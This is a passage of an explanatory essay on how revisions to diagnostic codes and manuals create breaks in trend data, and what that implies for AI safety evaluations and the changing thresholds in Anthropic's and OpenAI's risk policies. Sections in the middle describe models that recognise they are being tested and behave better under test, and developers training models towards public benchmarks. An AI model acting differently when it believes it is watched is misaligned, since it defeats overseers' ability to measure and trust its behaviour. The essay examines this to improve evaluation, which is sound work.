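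The crosswalk for these diagnoses is fairly simple, so Stewart and colleagues looked at the record software. A doctor can type a few words into it and choose from the diagnosis codes it suggests. At one site with a large fall, 31 phrases had led to the ICD-9-CM code for unspecified psychosis. Eleven of them contained "confusion" and five contained "dementia". After the switch, only 16 of the 31 led to the corresponding ICD-10-CM code. Those about confusion or dementia led to other codes, such as disorientation, or to none. At the site with the smallest fall, 13 of the 14 phrases contained "psychosis", so the old count there had probably included fewer confused patients.

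A doctor who typed "confusion" for an elderly patient could therefore have recorded a psychosis in September and disorientation in October. Stewart and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they examined the phrases at only two sites and didn't check patients' charts. But in earlier work, many patients with an ICD-9-CM diagnosis of psychosis had no clear psychotic symptoms, especially older adults in general medical settings. The fall was probably an artefact, but the lower figure may be more accurate.

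Rates of most chronic conditions also stayed similar among Department of Veterans Affairs patients. But *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* found large decreases in some mental health and substance use conditions, and could not determine why.

### The rise in recorded self-harm

Recorded self-harm rose instead. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor who treated a deliberate overdose entered one code for the poisoning and another for its cause, and the second code was often missing. ICD-10-CM includes the intent in the poisoning code, so the doctor has to specify it. Stewart, Crawford and Simon (2017), in *Changes in Coding of Suicide Attempts or Self-Harm*, found an abrupt rise in self-inflicted injuries and poisonings in October 2015, with a similar pattern across health systems. Injuries of undetermined intent fell at the same time, by amounts that varied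 widely between systems. They concluded that these changes were almost certainly artefacts.

A follow-up, *Impact of the transition from ICD9-CM to ICD10-CM on measuring rates* (2026), applied segmented regression to children and adolescents in nine health systems, with 15 months on each side of the switch. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the monthly rate of self-harm jumped by 38.5 per 100,000, and its slope then increased by 6.5 per 100,000 a month. By the fifteenth month, the rate was about 130 per 100,000 above the old trend (38.5 + 14 × 6.5), and the steeper slope accounted for 91 of that. Among 6- to 11-year-olds, the slope changed by only 0.18.

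The new codes can explain the jump, but the change of slope is harder to interpret. Doctors may have taken months to get used to the codes, or self-harm may really have been rising faster. The seasons could also have contributed, because the 15 months before the switch contain two summers and one autumn, while the 15 months after contain one summer and two autumns. If teenagers harm themselves more often during the school year, a model without a seasonal adjustment would include some of that difference in its estimate of the new codes' effect.

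An analyst who treats the changeover month as an ordinary month may also mistake a temporary disturbance for part of a lasting change. In Kentucky, the share of injury records with a cause code dropped in October 2015, the changeover month, and recovered in November, according to *Interrupted time series design*. It is safer to leave out the changeover month or give it a separate term in the model.

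### Payment categories that changed overnight

Most analysts use systems that group individual ICD-10-CM codes into broader categories, and someone had to decide where each new code belonged. Ellis and colleagues tested three of these systems on eight years of insurance records, covering an average of 22 million people under 65 each month.

None of the 19 broad WHO chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, changed by 20% or more at the switch. But 20 of the 127 categories that HHS uses to divide money among health plans did, and so did 46 of the 282 categories in a system that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality maintains. Some of the largest changes in the HHS system were in pairs of related categories. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of people.

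| HHS category | People per 10,000, September 2015 | Step at the switch | Step in people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | +1.2 |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | 2.85 | −31.6% | −0.9 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.5 | +92.4% | +25.4 |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.8 | −19.1% | −22.3 |

The numbers of people in each pair nearly cancel out, although the percentages look unrelated. One would expect this if the switch had moved patients from one category to another, and a review by the research team supports that explanation. In 2015, HHS began counting non-STEMI, a common type of heart attack, in its heart attack category. The other system already did so, and its heart attack figures showed no meaningful step. For diabetes, ICD-10-CM introduced single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar, and HHS counts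 these as complicated diabetes.

Artefacts can also develop gradually. Ellis and colleagues found that doctors rarely used some of the new codes in 2015 and 2016 but used them more regularly in 2017, which explains part of the steeper trend in complicated diabetes. A change of slope after a revision is therefore weak evidence of a real change. This is another reason to be cautious about the adolescent self-harm figures.

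Statistical significance is not enough to identify a break that matters. A straight line failed to fit about 58% of the categories in each system, including 11 of the WHO chapters, where all the steps were small. The model allowed only for straight lines, so some of these failures may reflect trends that were curved all along.

### Autism in Denmark

Recorded autism in Denmark rose markedly after two changes within about a year. In 1994 psychiatrists moved from ICD-8, which classified autism as a form of schizophrenia, to the broader criteria of ICD-10. In 1995 the national health registers began to include diagnoses from outpatient visits as well as hospital admissions.

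Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, estimated how much of the rise came from these changes. They followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until the end of 2011. Every child was born before either change, so each birth year had some time under the old rules and some under the new ones. A child born in 1984 turned ten in 1994, the year of the new criteria, while a child born in 1990 turned four. They used a Cox model, which estimates the rate of new diagnoses as children grow older, and included one factor that switched on in 1994 and another in 1995. The rise across birth years that remained after this adjustment was the part the two changes couldn't explain.

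| Change in reporting | Share of the rise explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria alone | 33% | 0% to 70% |
| Outpatient records alone | 42% | 14% to 69% |
| Both together | 60% | 33% to 87% |

The separate shares add up to 75%, not 60%, probably because the changes came so close together that each estimate includes some of the other change's effect. The Transmitter's *Rise in autism fueled mainly by diagnostic changes* described the outpatient records as contributing "another 42 percent", which counts the overlap twice.

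About 40% of the rise remained unexplained, although the interval allows for anything from 13% to 67%. *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism* (Olesen, 2014), an announcement from Aarhus University, quotes Hansen as saying that one "cannot really talk about an autism epidemic", which is a stronger claim than such a wide interval supports. Parner stressed in the same announcement that researchers still had to look for the causes of the rest. These could include a real increase and, as The Transmitter suggests, growing public awareness. The model can't separate the two, because it measures only the effects of changes whose dates the researchers supplied.

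### Signs of an artefact

Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2023), in *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes*, studied suicide-related hospital visits by teenagers in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019. They found a rise in 2012 and a sharper one in 2016–2017, mainly in diagnoses of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide).

The rise in 2012 followed new advice to screen girls and women for depression every year. The later rise followed a reversal in the coding instructions. When ICD-10-CM came into use, hospitals could not record suicidal ideation alongside a main diagnosis of a mental disorder, but from October 2016 they were instructed to do so. Rates of self-harm, attempted suicide and completed suicide in the state stayed roughly flat throughout. If thoughts of suicide had really multiplied, at least one of these rates would probably have changed.

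An analyst who looked only for a step in October 2015 would have missed the change of instructions a year later. Each of the usual signs of an artefact has some such weakness:

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Step on the changeover date | Psychosis in October 2015 | Instructions may change later, or something real may happen in the same month |
| Opposite step in a related category | Heart attack and unstable angina | A small percentage fall in a large category is easy to overlook |
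| Differences between sites | Psychosis fell by 30% at some sites and 60% at others | A new code structure can affect every site alike, as it did for self-harm |
| No change in an outcome measured another way | Suicides in New Jersey | The other outcome may be too rare to show a change |

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one. In 2020, the US drug use survey changed its criteria and the pandemic disrupted its interviews, so the date alone couldn't identify the cause of that year's jump.

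Analysts can also get better evidence by planning the changeover. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend introducing a change in different places at different times, or withdrawing it to see whether the effect reverses. Suppose a laboratory monitors an AI service in four regions and wants to adopt a new rubric. It could switch one region each month while keeping the model the same. If the failure rate in each region jumps when that region's rubric changes, the rubric is almost certainly the cause. A rise in all four regions in the same month must have another cause.

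A control series also helps. A laboratory that revises only its rubric for cyberattack requests can check whether failures on weapons requests, which it still grades the old way, rose at the same time. The comparison works only if the new rubric doesn't change which requests graders assign to each category.

### Mistaking a real rise for an artefact

Analysts who have found one artefact may be too ready to blame measurement for everything. Youth suicides were roughly flat in New Jersey, but Corredor-Waldron and Currie cite a national suicide rate for those aged 15 to 19 that rose from 6.7 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.8 in 2017. Someone who used the New Jersey findings to dismiss the national trend would have missed a real increase in deaths.

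Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us*, examined the national figures for those aged 10 to 19 from 2006 to 2021. Reported suicidal behaviours, which include suicidal ideation, rose by 233%. The separate measures give a very different picture:

| Measure | Change, 2006–2021 | Rate per 100,000 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits with suicidal ideation | +459% | 892 |
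| Emergency visits for self-harm | +71% | 382 |
| Suicides | +66% | 6.8 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that young people's mental health did deteriorate, but by much less than the combined figure suggests. They put the true rise in mental disorders below 30% to 50%. The suicide count is especially useful because American death statistics had used ICD-10 since 1999, so the switch in clinical records couldn't have caused the increase in suicides. But less stigma could make doctors more willing to record a death as suicide, and suicides may have different causes from other suicidal behaviour.

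It can be harmful to mistake an artefact for a real trend or to dismiss a real trend as an artefact. If a laboratory's new rubric adds ten failures per 1,000 conversations and the total rises by fifteen, the revision doesn't explain the other five. Even when a revision could have raised the figures, the laboratory should estimate by how much before it discounts the rise, and then investigate whatever is left.

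An independent measure can show a change only if the events it counts are common enough. Emergency visits involving suicidal ideation outnumber suicides by about 130 to 1, so a state or county may have too few deaths to confirm or rule out a trend. AI laboratories have the same difficulty with serious real-world harm. A month with no known attacks aided by a model is weak evidence about whether the model has become more willing to help with them.

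### When an unchanged test comes to measure something else

All of these methods test for the effect of a known change. Results in a series can also stop being comparable while the criteria stay the same, because the people or models under study respond to being classified.

In psychiatry, the philosopher Ian Hacking called such responses looping effects. Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, explains that people recognise themselves in a diagnosis and change how they behave and understand their experience. Professionals may then have to revise the diagnosis to fit the changed people. Hacking's best-known examples include multiple personality and autism. Haslam suggests that a broader idea of mental disorder could also make people more willing to discuss their experiences and seek treatment. The number of diagnoses would then rise without a sudden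 jump when a new edition of the manual is published. Haslam describes these as possible effects, and the article has more evidence about changes in the manuals than about changes in people.

Payment rules are a more concrete comparison because they influence the people who keep the records. Corredor-Waldron and Currie point out that hospitals often receive more money for patients with more secondary diagnoses. A 2007 change to Medicare payments increased this extra payment for some secondary diagnoses of mental illness. The change applied only to elderly patients, but Choi and colleagues think it spread to other insurers. From 2006 to 2021, secondary diagnoses of mental illness in young people's emergency visits rose by 44%, while primary diagnoses rose by 30%. The difference is consistent with the payment incentive but doesn't prove that the incentive caused it.

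AI developers have similar incentives and much more control over the result. They know many of the public tests and can train the next model with them in mind. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests like those in a well-known safety test, the model might still help when a user phrases the same request differently. Its score would then improve more than its behaviour in ordinary use. This effect can appear in the next model, whereas looping effects in psychiatry may take years to spread through a culture.

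Some models also recognise when they are being evaluated, as developers have reported in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. During a test, a model may write that the scenario looks artificial or that someone is probably testing it. This matters if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose three successive models help with 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but with only 1% of those they recognise as tests. The models differ only in how often they recognise a test.

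| | Test requests recognised | Failure rate on the test | Failure rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

The measured failure rate falls by about four-fifths, although the models are no safer in use. Segmented regression can't detect the problem because the criteria never changed, so there is no changeover date to test. Re-running an old model doesn't reveal it either. Model 1 will still score about 9%, which confirms that the grader and harness are stable but not that the test measures the same thing in model 3.

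The analogy with the manuals is weakest here because each AI model is a new subject, so a large change between two models can be real. Most patients in October 2015 were the same people as in September, so analysts could attribute a sudden change to the new codes. METR's estimated doubling time changed because METR revised its tasks, and it could examine the effect by running the same models on both versions. When a model has been trained towards a test or recognises it, evaluators have no such pair of versions to compare.

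A laboratory can still look for it by measuring the same behaviour in another way:

- **A private set of similar requests.** If failures fall on the public requests but not on the private ones, developers have probably trained towards the public set. A model may recognise both sets as tests, though, so equal scores don't rule out evaluation awareness.
- **Requests from real use.** The laboratory can give the model anonymised requests from users, with the surrounding conversation, and compare its failure rate with the one on the test. The two sets should contain requests of similar severity.
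- **A count of remarks about testing.** Graders can record whether the model mentions a test and report failure rates with and without such remarks. This count is a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Making a test more realistic will usually create a new break in the results. If model 3 recognises only 20% of the requests in a revised test, its measured failure rate rises from 1.9% to 8.2%. The jump is an artefact of the revision, but the new figure is much closer to the true 10%. The fall in recorded psychosis may also have resulted from better measurement.

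System cards sometimes warn that readers can't compare a score with the one in an earlier card because the developer has changed the test. Scores may not be comparable even without such a warning, because the developer may have kept the test but changed how it trains the models. A card that reports scores for several generations of models should state whether the test was public when the developer trained each model, and how often each model's output included a remark about being tested.

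## Past decisions and the timing of the next revision

When the criteria change, someone has to decide whether determinations based on the older scores still hold, even if the old and new scores carry a warning that they aren't comparable. A determination is a formal decision based on a result, such as a diagnosis that gives a child access to therapy or a laboratory's finding that a model is below a risk threshold.

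### The autism diagnoses that people could keep

DSM-5 merged autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and a residual category of similar conditions into autism spectrum disorder. Rachel Cooper explains in *Understanding the DSM-5* that this alarmed families because children in the United States with one of the old diagnoses were often entitled to very expensive one-to-one therapy, and could lose it if they lost the diagnosis. Renaming the condition would have done little harm, but the revisers also changed several criteria at once. Studies of the draft predicted that many people with Asperger's disorder would not qualify for the new diagnosis, and that some would get a speech-related diagnosis instead.

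Autism groups protested, and legislators in several states, including Connecticut and Illinois, proposed bills to keep everyone with a DSM-IV diagnosis eligible for services. The revisers then added a note to the criteria. It instructs clinicians to diagnose autism spectrum disorder in anyone with a "well-established" DSM-IV diagnosis of one of the three old conditions, even if the person does not meet the new criteria. The note has no end date, and clinicians have to judge what "well-established" means.

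The note protected people who already had a diagnosis, but not those first assessed later. In the CDC's comparison of children's records, the fall in cases occurred mainly among children with no earlier diagnosis or special-education classification. Two children with the same symptoms could therefore be treated differently because a doctor saw one in 2012 and the other in 2014.

The note also created a population selected by two rules. Cooper calls the note "extraordinary" and finds it inconceivable that researchers could use it, because their sample would then mix people who meet the DSM-5 criteria with a few who meet only the old ones.

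Letting existing diagnoses stand when the criteria change also hides the break in a series. Consider a hypothetical register of 1,500 autistic children aged 3 to 17, 100 at each age, all diagnosed at age 3. New criteria would exclude 10 of every 100. If doctors reassessed everyone, the register would drop to 1,350 at once, and an analyst could see the step. If existing diagnoses stood, the register would lose 10 children a year for 15 years, as 90 newly diagnosed children replaced each 100 who aged out. The total drop would be the same, but it would look like a slow, real decline, and segmented regression would find no jump on the changeover date.

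### Letting a decision stand, deciding again or reporting both

Suppose a laboratory released a model because it helped with 21 of 500 cyberattack requests, or 4.2%, and the limit was 5%. A year later the laboratory adopts a stricter rubric that also counts partial help. It re-scores the stored answers and finds 34 failures, or 6.8%.

The laboratory could let the old determination stand, as DSM-5 did. Customers have built products on the model and would have to replace it if the determination were withdrawn. Letting it stand also makes stricter criteria easier to adopt, because nobody has to give up what they already have. But if a newer model scores 5.6% on the new rubric, the laboratory would have to hold it back while still selling the older, worse model.

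The case for letting past determinations stand is also weaker for AI models than in psychiatry. The autism note protected patients, who would have suffered if their diagnoses had been reversed, for example by losing therapy. Letting a model's determination stand benefits the developer and its customers, while much of the risk falls on people who might be attacked with the model's help.

Redoing a past decision under the revised test holds the older model to the same standard as the newer one. This requires the older model's stored answers or access to the model itself, and it can make decisions unstable when scores are close to the limit. It also gives the developer a reason not to improve the test, since a stricter version could force the developer to withdraw a product.

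As a compromise, the laboratory could publish both results (4.2% under the old rubric and 6.8% under the new one) for a fixed period, say three months, and keep the model on sale while it adds safeguards. After that, it would apply only the new rubric. It has to put the end date in writing from the start, or the exception may become permanent. For the most severe harms, even three months may be too long, and the laboratory should apply the stricter result immediately.

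How soon a laboratory should revisit a past decision also depends on why the criteria changed. If the old grader was faulty, as in VLA-Arena, the old determination never had proper support, and the laboratory should decide again at once. A transition period makes more sense when the old test worked as intended and the laboratory has only raised its standards.

Some old determinations carry over without new work. If a laboratory narrows its definition of "dangerous" so that any model meeting the new definition would also have met the old one, a model that did not meet the old definition does not meet the new one either. Only the models that met the old definition need another decision.

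| Revision | Models judged below the old threshold | Models judged above it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bar for danger | Still below | Decide again |
| Lower bar for danger | Decide again | Still above |
| Different tasks or a different concept of danger | Decide again | Decide again |

### Earlier determinations under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds and the protections that should accompany them. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

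Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and discusses whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic therefore reassesses older models that are still deployed, using the thresholds that apply at the time. This is close to remaking each decision on a schedule, although Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group and doesn't have to repeat their tests.

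The policy also requires Anthropic to review some past decisions. If it deployed a model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still appears reasonable in light of new information. But no clause covers what happens to an earlier determination when a test or threshold changes. Anthropic doesn't have to assess a model under both the old and the new threshold, and the reports no longer cover a model once it has been withdrawn from both public and internal use.

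The threshold for automated AI research shows why such a clause would help. Anthropic changed its definition several times in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic determines that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't cross "AI R&D-4", the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 introduces a different test, which includes whether AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
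| 2 April | Version 3.1 specifies that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 specifies that AI tools which merely offset a slowdown don't meet the threshold |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that the model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic states in a stock-market filing that the company has met it |

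Two weeks after the February determination, Anthropic replaced the threshold it was based on. Part of the determination still applies. There are two ways to meet the current threshold. One is for a model to replace the whole research staff, which it can't do if it can't do the work of entry-level researchers. The other is a doubling of the rate of progress, which a finding about one model doesn't rule out because many models working together could cause it.

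A hypothetical case illustrates the July change. The policy measures progress by how much "effective" computing power grows in a year, so doubling the rate means fitting two years' growth into one. A baseline of 9-fold growth would have to become 81-fold. Suppose the fastest sustained growth before AI contributed much was 9-fold, and that growth now would be 3-fold without AI tools but is 9-fold with them. AI has then doubled the rate from what it would otherwise be, since 3 × 3 = 9, but growth is no faster than its earlier record. The threshold is therefore not met under version 3.4, though it could have been met under one reading of the earlier wording.

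Anthropic made the April change after readers found the wording unclear. In its log of updates, it says the change didn't significantly alter the substance of the policy, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold. As with the fix to VLA-Arena, calling a change minor doesn't show whether it would have altered any determination. Anthropic could have settled that by applying both wordings to Opus 4.6.

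*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that the two November statements can both be true, even though they look contradictory. The system card is about a single model, while the filing is about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The distinction matters because the policy requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If only the company as a whole has crossed it, people could disagree about whether the requirement applies.

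The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy has no such unconditional commitment. The stated reason is that a pause by one careful developer could leave the lead to less careful ones. So "threshold crossed" would mean something different in 2026 than in 2023 even if the tests were identical, much as an autism diagnosis would matter less to a family if therapy no longer depended on it.

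The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has publicly corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". In its February report, the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. New facts prompted this correction, not new criteria, but the same format would suit a change of criteria equally well, because readers can see the old judgement, the new one and the reason for the difference.

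A determination may also need review because its evidence was weak. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the outside reviewers concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. They thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Keeping this determination when the threshold changes would preserve a conclusion that was already in dispute.

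### Earlier determinations under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each.

OpenAI has to assess new frontier models under the framework. It also has to reassess an existing model if the company changes the conditions of deployment so much that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies, for instance by releasing the model's weights. A revised test or threshold doesn't trigger a reassessment, and the framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's regular report on all deployed models.

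Some ratings made under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have no equivalent in version 2. Under the first version, from 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in categories that included persuasion. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion. Version 2 has neither a medium level nor a persuasion category, so that rating, like the old "profanity" category in the invented taxonomy, can't be translated. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. That may be a good reason to stop measuring persuasion, but a user of GPT-4o can't tell from it whether the old finding still deserves attention.

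A revision can also change the burden of proof for a determination. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. In February, Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that it did. Even with identical test results, a company that treats a model as dangerous unless it can rule the danger out may reach a different decision from one that waits for positive evidence of danger.

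Both companies could close most of these gaps by recording with each determination the test version, the threshold wording, the burden of proof, and the changes that would reopen the decision. They would then be choosing the rule for old determinations before they knew which of their products it would affect.

### Large editions and small updates

The DSM has mostly changed in large steps. The American Psychiatric Association appointed the leaders of the DSM-5 revision in 2006 and published the manual in 2013. Cooper says the process involved hundreds of experts and cost millions of dollars, and argues that this has made the criteria hard to change. She compares the manual to the QWERTY keyboard, which is still in use because so many people have learned it. Clinicians, researchers, insurers, patients and legislators all rely on the criteria, so almost any revision upsets someone. The revisers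 couldn't agree on new criteria for personality disorders in time, so they reprinted the ones from DSM-IV.

According to Surís and colleagues, the American Psychiatric Association dropped the Roman numeral from DSM-5 partly so that it could publish smaller updates as DSM-5.1, DSM-5.2 and so on, as often as needed. It has never used those numbers, and the next version was DSM-5-TR. But it has adopted a procedure for changes between editions. Anyone can submit a proposal with supporting evidence at any time. Expert committees review it, the public can comment, and the association's elected bodies vote on it. Prolonged grief disorder entered the manual this way. In January 2026, a committee of the association published initial plans for the next manual, which it wants to turn into a "living document" and rename the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*.

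WHO designed ICD-11 for regular updates, with different schedules for different parts. WHO can add search terms to the index continuously and change detailed categories once a year, but it changes the main categories that countries use for international statistics only every five years. Every concept also has a permanent identifier separate from its code, so software can still find a disorder that moves to another chapter and gets a new code. Countries can continue to report under the previous edition during a transition period of at least five years from January 2022.

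*Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* summarises the arguments of the psychiatrists Jablensky and Kendell against frequent revisions. They warned that frequent revisions may keep clinicians from absorbing the manuals, slow research and damage the credibility of psychiatry. They also argued for waiting because a major research breakthrough might change the classification and because users were satisfied with the existing editions.

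Hoping for a breakthrough proved a poor reason for delay. According to Cooper, the planners of DSM-5 expected discoveries in genetics and neuroscience to transform the manual, but these didn't arrive in time. The argument that people need time to absorb each revision has held up better, and it applies to AI as well. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the company's August report but notes that it adds 186 pages, almost all new. Few people outside the company will read that much every few months and also track which threshold has moved.

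Revising slowly also has drawbacks. A large edition changes many things at once, so its effects are hard to predict or separate, as the dispute over autism showed. AI tests also go out of date much faster than lists of symptoms, because questions leak and tasks become too easy for newer models. A safety test revised on the DSM's schedule would not have been updated between GPT-4 and the present models.

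Small updates are easier to measure one at a time, but their effects can add up unnoticed. Suppose a laboratory updates its rubric six times and each update raises the failure rate by half a percentage point. If its bridging studies can reliably detect only shifts of two points or more, each update will probably look harmless, although together they raise the rate by three points. The laboratory should therefore compare each new version with a fixed base version as well as with the previous one.

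ICD-11 makes different kinds of changes at different intervals, which would suit AI evaluations better than a single schedule. A laboratory could replace leaked tasks every month, revise its criteria once or twice a year, and move its release threshold only on dates announced in advance. If each task and each line of the rubric had a permanent identifier, the laboratory could compute results on only those that had not changed. It would have to fix a faulty grader immediately, whatever the schedule.

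Announced dates also help when a developer revises the test that its own model must pass. A developer that can change the criteria at any time can do so after an inconvenient result, and may sincerely believe that the result exposed a flaw in the test. If new criteria apply only to models whose testing hasn't begun, the developer can still correct the test but can't use the correction to pass the model that prompted it.

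### The record of reasons

Wakefield (2015), in *DSM-5, psychiatric epidemiology and the false positives problem*, complains that scholars can't find out why the revisers made many of their decisions. The American Psychiatric Association had published Source Books with the reasoning and evidence behind each change in DSM-IV, but it planned nothing comparable for DSM-5. Draft proposals and their rationales appeared on a website but were later removed. The association did not publish the comments it received, and working group members signed confidentiality agreements.

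The association also kept the deliberations of its Scientific Review Committee secret. It had set up this committee to judge the evidence for each proposed change after critics objected to the drafts. The committee rejected many proposals, and working groups sometimes went ahead with them anyway. Readers of the finished manual can't tell which of its changes the committee had rejected.

The leaders of the revision replied that their process was "the most open and inclusive ever". Anyone could indeed read the drafts and send in comments. Wakefield's objection is about the record of the reasoning left afterwards. Members of some working groups, such as the one on substance use, published their reasoning, but Wakefield notes that such papers are scattered and may not give the final rationale.

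Readers can debate how the substance use group chose its threshold only because the group published its reasoning. Wakefield objects to the group's decision to match the DSM-IV total, because the group had already judged abuse to be an invalid category. The total therefore included people who, in the group's own view, had no valid disorder. Readers may still side with the group, which wanted to avoid leaving people without treatment.

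An AI developer could make the same choice by raising its release limit to match a stricter rubric, so that its old decisions stay the same. This is reasonable if the old limit reflected a considered view of acceptable risk, but if the old rubric missed dangerous answers, raising the limit preserves those mistakes. Outsiders can tell which is true only if the developer publishes its reasons and the same models' scores under both rubrics.

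Anthropic's policy does better than DSM-5 on some of this. The company has to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and record what changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on thresholds that changed since the last report. The policy's changelog gives reasons for several changes, including that the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". It doesn't include objections from staff or outside experts, or explain how the changes affect existing determinations.

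### Financial ties and who approves a change

Cooper reports that the American Psychiatric Association earned $5–6 million a year from sales of DSM-IV between 2005 and 2011, much of it from other professionals who needed the codes for insurance forms. This income gives the association a reason to keep the manual acceptable to its buyers.

Critics have paid more attention to the drug industry, which may gain customers when a diagnosis widens. Lisa Cosgrove and Sheldon Krimsky reported in 2012 that 69% of the DSM-5 task force members had ties to the industry. The association answered that it required members to disclose their interests and to limit their annual income from industry to $10,000 while they worked on the manual. Its leaders also suggested that critics had financial motives, because two prominent critics who had led earlier revisions still received royalties from DSM-IV products.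 Wakefield calls the suggestion absurd.

Neither side has shown that money changed a particular criterion. A tie to a company is a reason to check a decision but isn't evidence that it was wrong, and the same applies to a critic's royalties. The secrecy made the dispute worse, because a full record would have let outsiders judge each change by the evidence for it instead of by its authors' income.

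An AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest than the psychiatrists who revise the DSM, because its own product is being tested. The developer writes the test, runs it, decides what the result means and earns money if the product is released. It may also be the only organisation with enough access to write a good test, which is the main argument for letting it do so.

Anthropic has strict rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people who do the review can't have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, has to approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review at any time. But these reviewers don't examine changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose those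 changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, even if many readers took it for a binding promise. Events in 2026 also give some evidence that Anthropic does not move thresholds only to avoid crossing them. The July revision resolved an ambiguity in favour of "not crossed", but four months later the company declared that it had met the threshold.

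That is one case, and a safeguard shouldn't depend on a company's good intentions. Anthropic already tries not to weaken its safety goals simply because it can't achieve them, and it could apply the same principle to thresholds. A developer that relaxes a test within a few months of a release could be required to publish the model's results under both versions and have someone outside the release team approve the change.

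### How developers maintain safety benchmarks

All this assumes that somebody is revising the tests. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five developers of AI safety benchmarks described how they maintain them. Only one updated a benchmark regularly. This developer expects published questions to end up in training data almost at once, so estimates an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

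The benchmark developers knew that their benchmarks could go out of date, but they lacked the time, money and incentives to update them. One had dropped plans for improvements because nobody could tell whether anyone was using the benchmark. Another needed new data on mental health, which was hard to obtain.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the count of four out of five, because five interviews can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues also found the participants mainly through their own contacts and social media, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not weapons or cyberattacks.

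The participants who worked in industry evaluated their own products with internal tests, user logs and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, rather than relying on published benchmarks. One described a system that "constantly adapts". If this is typical, AI evaluation has both of the problems that psychiatrists argued about. Public tests stay the same after they stop being informative, while the tests that inform release decisions change constantly and leave no public record.

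Li and colleagues call for shared rules on when to update or retire a benchmark. They suggest triggers such as scores too high to distinguish between models, or test questions that no longer resemble what users ask. They also propose that standards bodies collect information on who uses each benchmark, which would give developers a reason to maintain it. Putting an expiry date on every published benchmark would be even easier. Users could then see that a test is out of date even if its developer has moved on to other work and won't announce it.
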